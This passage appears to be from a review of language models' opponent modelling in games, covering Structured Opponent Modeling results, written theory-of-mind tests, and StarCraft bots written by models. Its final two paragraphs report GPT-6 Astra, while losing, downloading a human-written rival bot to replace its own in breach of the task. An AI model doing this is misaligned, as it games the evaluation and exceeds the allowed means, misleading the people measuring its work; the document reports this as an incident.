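### An explicit model of the opponent

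Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, tested opponent modelling more directly. Their system, Structured Opponent Modeling, builds a causal graph of how an opponent makes decisions. Arrows run from observations, through the opponent's possible beliefs and reasoning, to the action. The system works as follows:

1. It begins with an arrow from every observation straight to the action.
2. After each round, a language model suggests why the opponent acted as they did. The system adds any intermediate beliefs or reasoning steps to the graph.
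3. It merges duplicates and keeps the steps that come up most often.
4. To predict the next action, it works through the graph in order. At each step, the language model consults examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions about that opponent.
5. It chooses its own action in response to the prediction.

In StarCraft, a chain might run from "their scout passed my aircraft factory" to "they expect aircraft" to "they will build anti-aircraft units". The middle step is the opponent's belief about the player, so a graph like this would count as theory of mind. Cao and colleagues caution that the arrows represent patterns inferred from behaviour, which may not be the real causes of the opponent's decisions.

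The system was tested in three games, none of them an RTS game, with GPT-4o playing all sides. In the first, a version of the beauty contest, players try to guess the number closest to 80 per cent of the average guess. The system won an average of 53 per cent of games across several kinds of opponent. The next best method, which prompts the model to reason recursively about what others will think, won 45 per cent. In an auction where players bid for water to stay alive, the system survived for 7.8 rounds on average and the recursive method for 7.1. The system also had the highest win rates in Undercover, a word game in which players try to work out who has a different secret word.

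The ablation used the number game, against opponents that reasoned step by step. Each row adds one component to the row above.

| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a simple graph | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate beliefs and reasoning | 27.1% | 51% |
| With removal of rarely used steps | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of successful reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

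This is good evidence that an explicit opponent model helped, which none of the StarCraft ablations in this section provide. The intermediate steps increased wins the most, although they reduced the prediction error by only 3.3 percentage points. A small improvement can matter a lot when only the closest guess wins. The form of the model may matter less, because recursive prompting alone won 54 per cent against the same opponents. The full system won 7 points more, but Cao and colleagues report a spread of plus or minus 11 points for its result.

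An opponent model built by one language model can also help another. Cao and colleagues gave the graph and examples built by GPT-4o to a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, without further training. Llama's win rate against the same opponent rose from 7 to 31 per cent.

Fog of war would make the method harder to use in StarCraft, because the system has to see what the opponent did to check its predictions, and a StarCraft player often learns this late or only from the replay. The system also saves the reasoning behind every correct prediction, including lucky ones. If an opponent chose among three openings at random, even worthless reasoning would be right a third of the time, and the system would save it as an example. Working through the graph also takes several calls to a language model, which adds to the delay.

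### Whether written tests predict play

Written tests of theory of mind are typically short stories based on the Sally-Anne test. The story supplies the relevant facts, and the question makes clear that a character's belief matters. In an RTS match, an agent has to notice for itself that the opponent's belief matters, estimate what the opponent has seen and act in time.

The number game results give an indirect reason to doubt that a model with a good score on a written test will also play well. GPT-4o won 4 per cent of games on its own and 61 per cent with Structured Opponent Modeling. The model was the same in both cases, so its test score could not have predicted the difference. GPT-4o could evidently reason about its opponents, but it did so much more effectively when a procedure required it.

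Play can also improve more than prediction does, as it did in the hide-and-seek study by Xie, Zhao and Wilson. A direct test would compare models' scores on written tests with how well they predict and beat people in an RTS game.

Working out a game's rules is another separate skill. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels in a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. It did this by turning each game's mechanics into compact logical rules. Those rules don't change when a player works them out, but a StarCraft opponent can change plans after noticing the player's response.

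### Bots written by language models

A language model's slowness no longer matters during play if it writes a complete bot before the match. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reports on a contest of this kind in October 2026. Each model had an hour to write a Protoss bot for the original StarCraft, starting from a program that could only mine. It could play practice games, read accounts of them and revise its code. Nine models wrote five bots each, and every bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents: ten competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots.

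OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first and its GPT-6.1 Sol second. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, with win rates between 37 and 39 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7 per cent of their games (about 19 of 270) against the best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. McPheeters notes that the one-hour limit contributed to this result, but that the contest's three two-player maps made it easier than a normal bot tournament.

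The ranking depends partly on the set-up. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were effectively tied in the first version of the contest. For the second version, McPheeters changed the software the models worked in, their reasoning settings and the scoring.

The models could model their opponents to some extent while preparing, because the 13 test opponents were also available for practice. For example, a model could lose to Stardust, read how it had lost and write a counter. Models that practised more against the seven strongest bots generally scored higher, although better models may also be better at choosing practice opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

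After the hour ended, each bot could respond to an opponent only in the ways its code allowed. The contest therefore tests programming and preparation for known opponents more than reading an unfamiliar one. McPheeters could test how well models read unfamiliar opponents by withholding some opponents from practice. LLM Skirmish, an earlier contest in which models write code for an RTS game, lets them change their strategies between a tournament's five rounds, so they can adapt to rivals that are also changing.

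GPT-6 Astra also tried to use someone else's bot on 2 October, between the two versions of the benchmark, in a three-way contest with Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, reports that GPT-6 Astra was struggling when it downloaded Stardust to replace its own bot. The task was to build a bot, and McPheeters restored the earlier code so that the run was "not contaminated", according to a post reproduced by Kicevski (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*.

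A model that swaps in a stronger bot can win games without understanding the opponent. Kotzer adds that, a few hours after restoring the code, McPheeters said GPT-6 Astra could beat top-tier bots. The 270 benchmark games against the top three are better evidence of its strength. McPheeters had turned off internet access for those runs, so the models could not download a rival's code.
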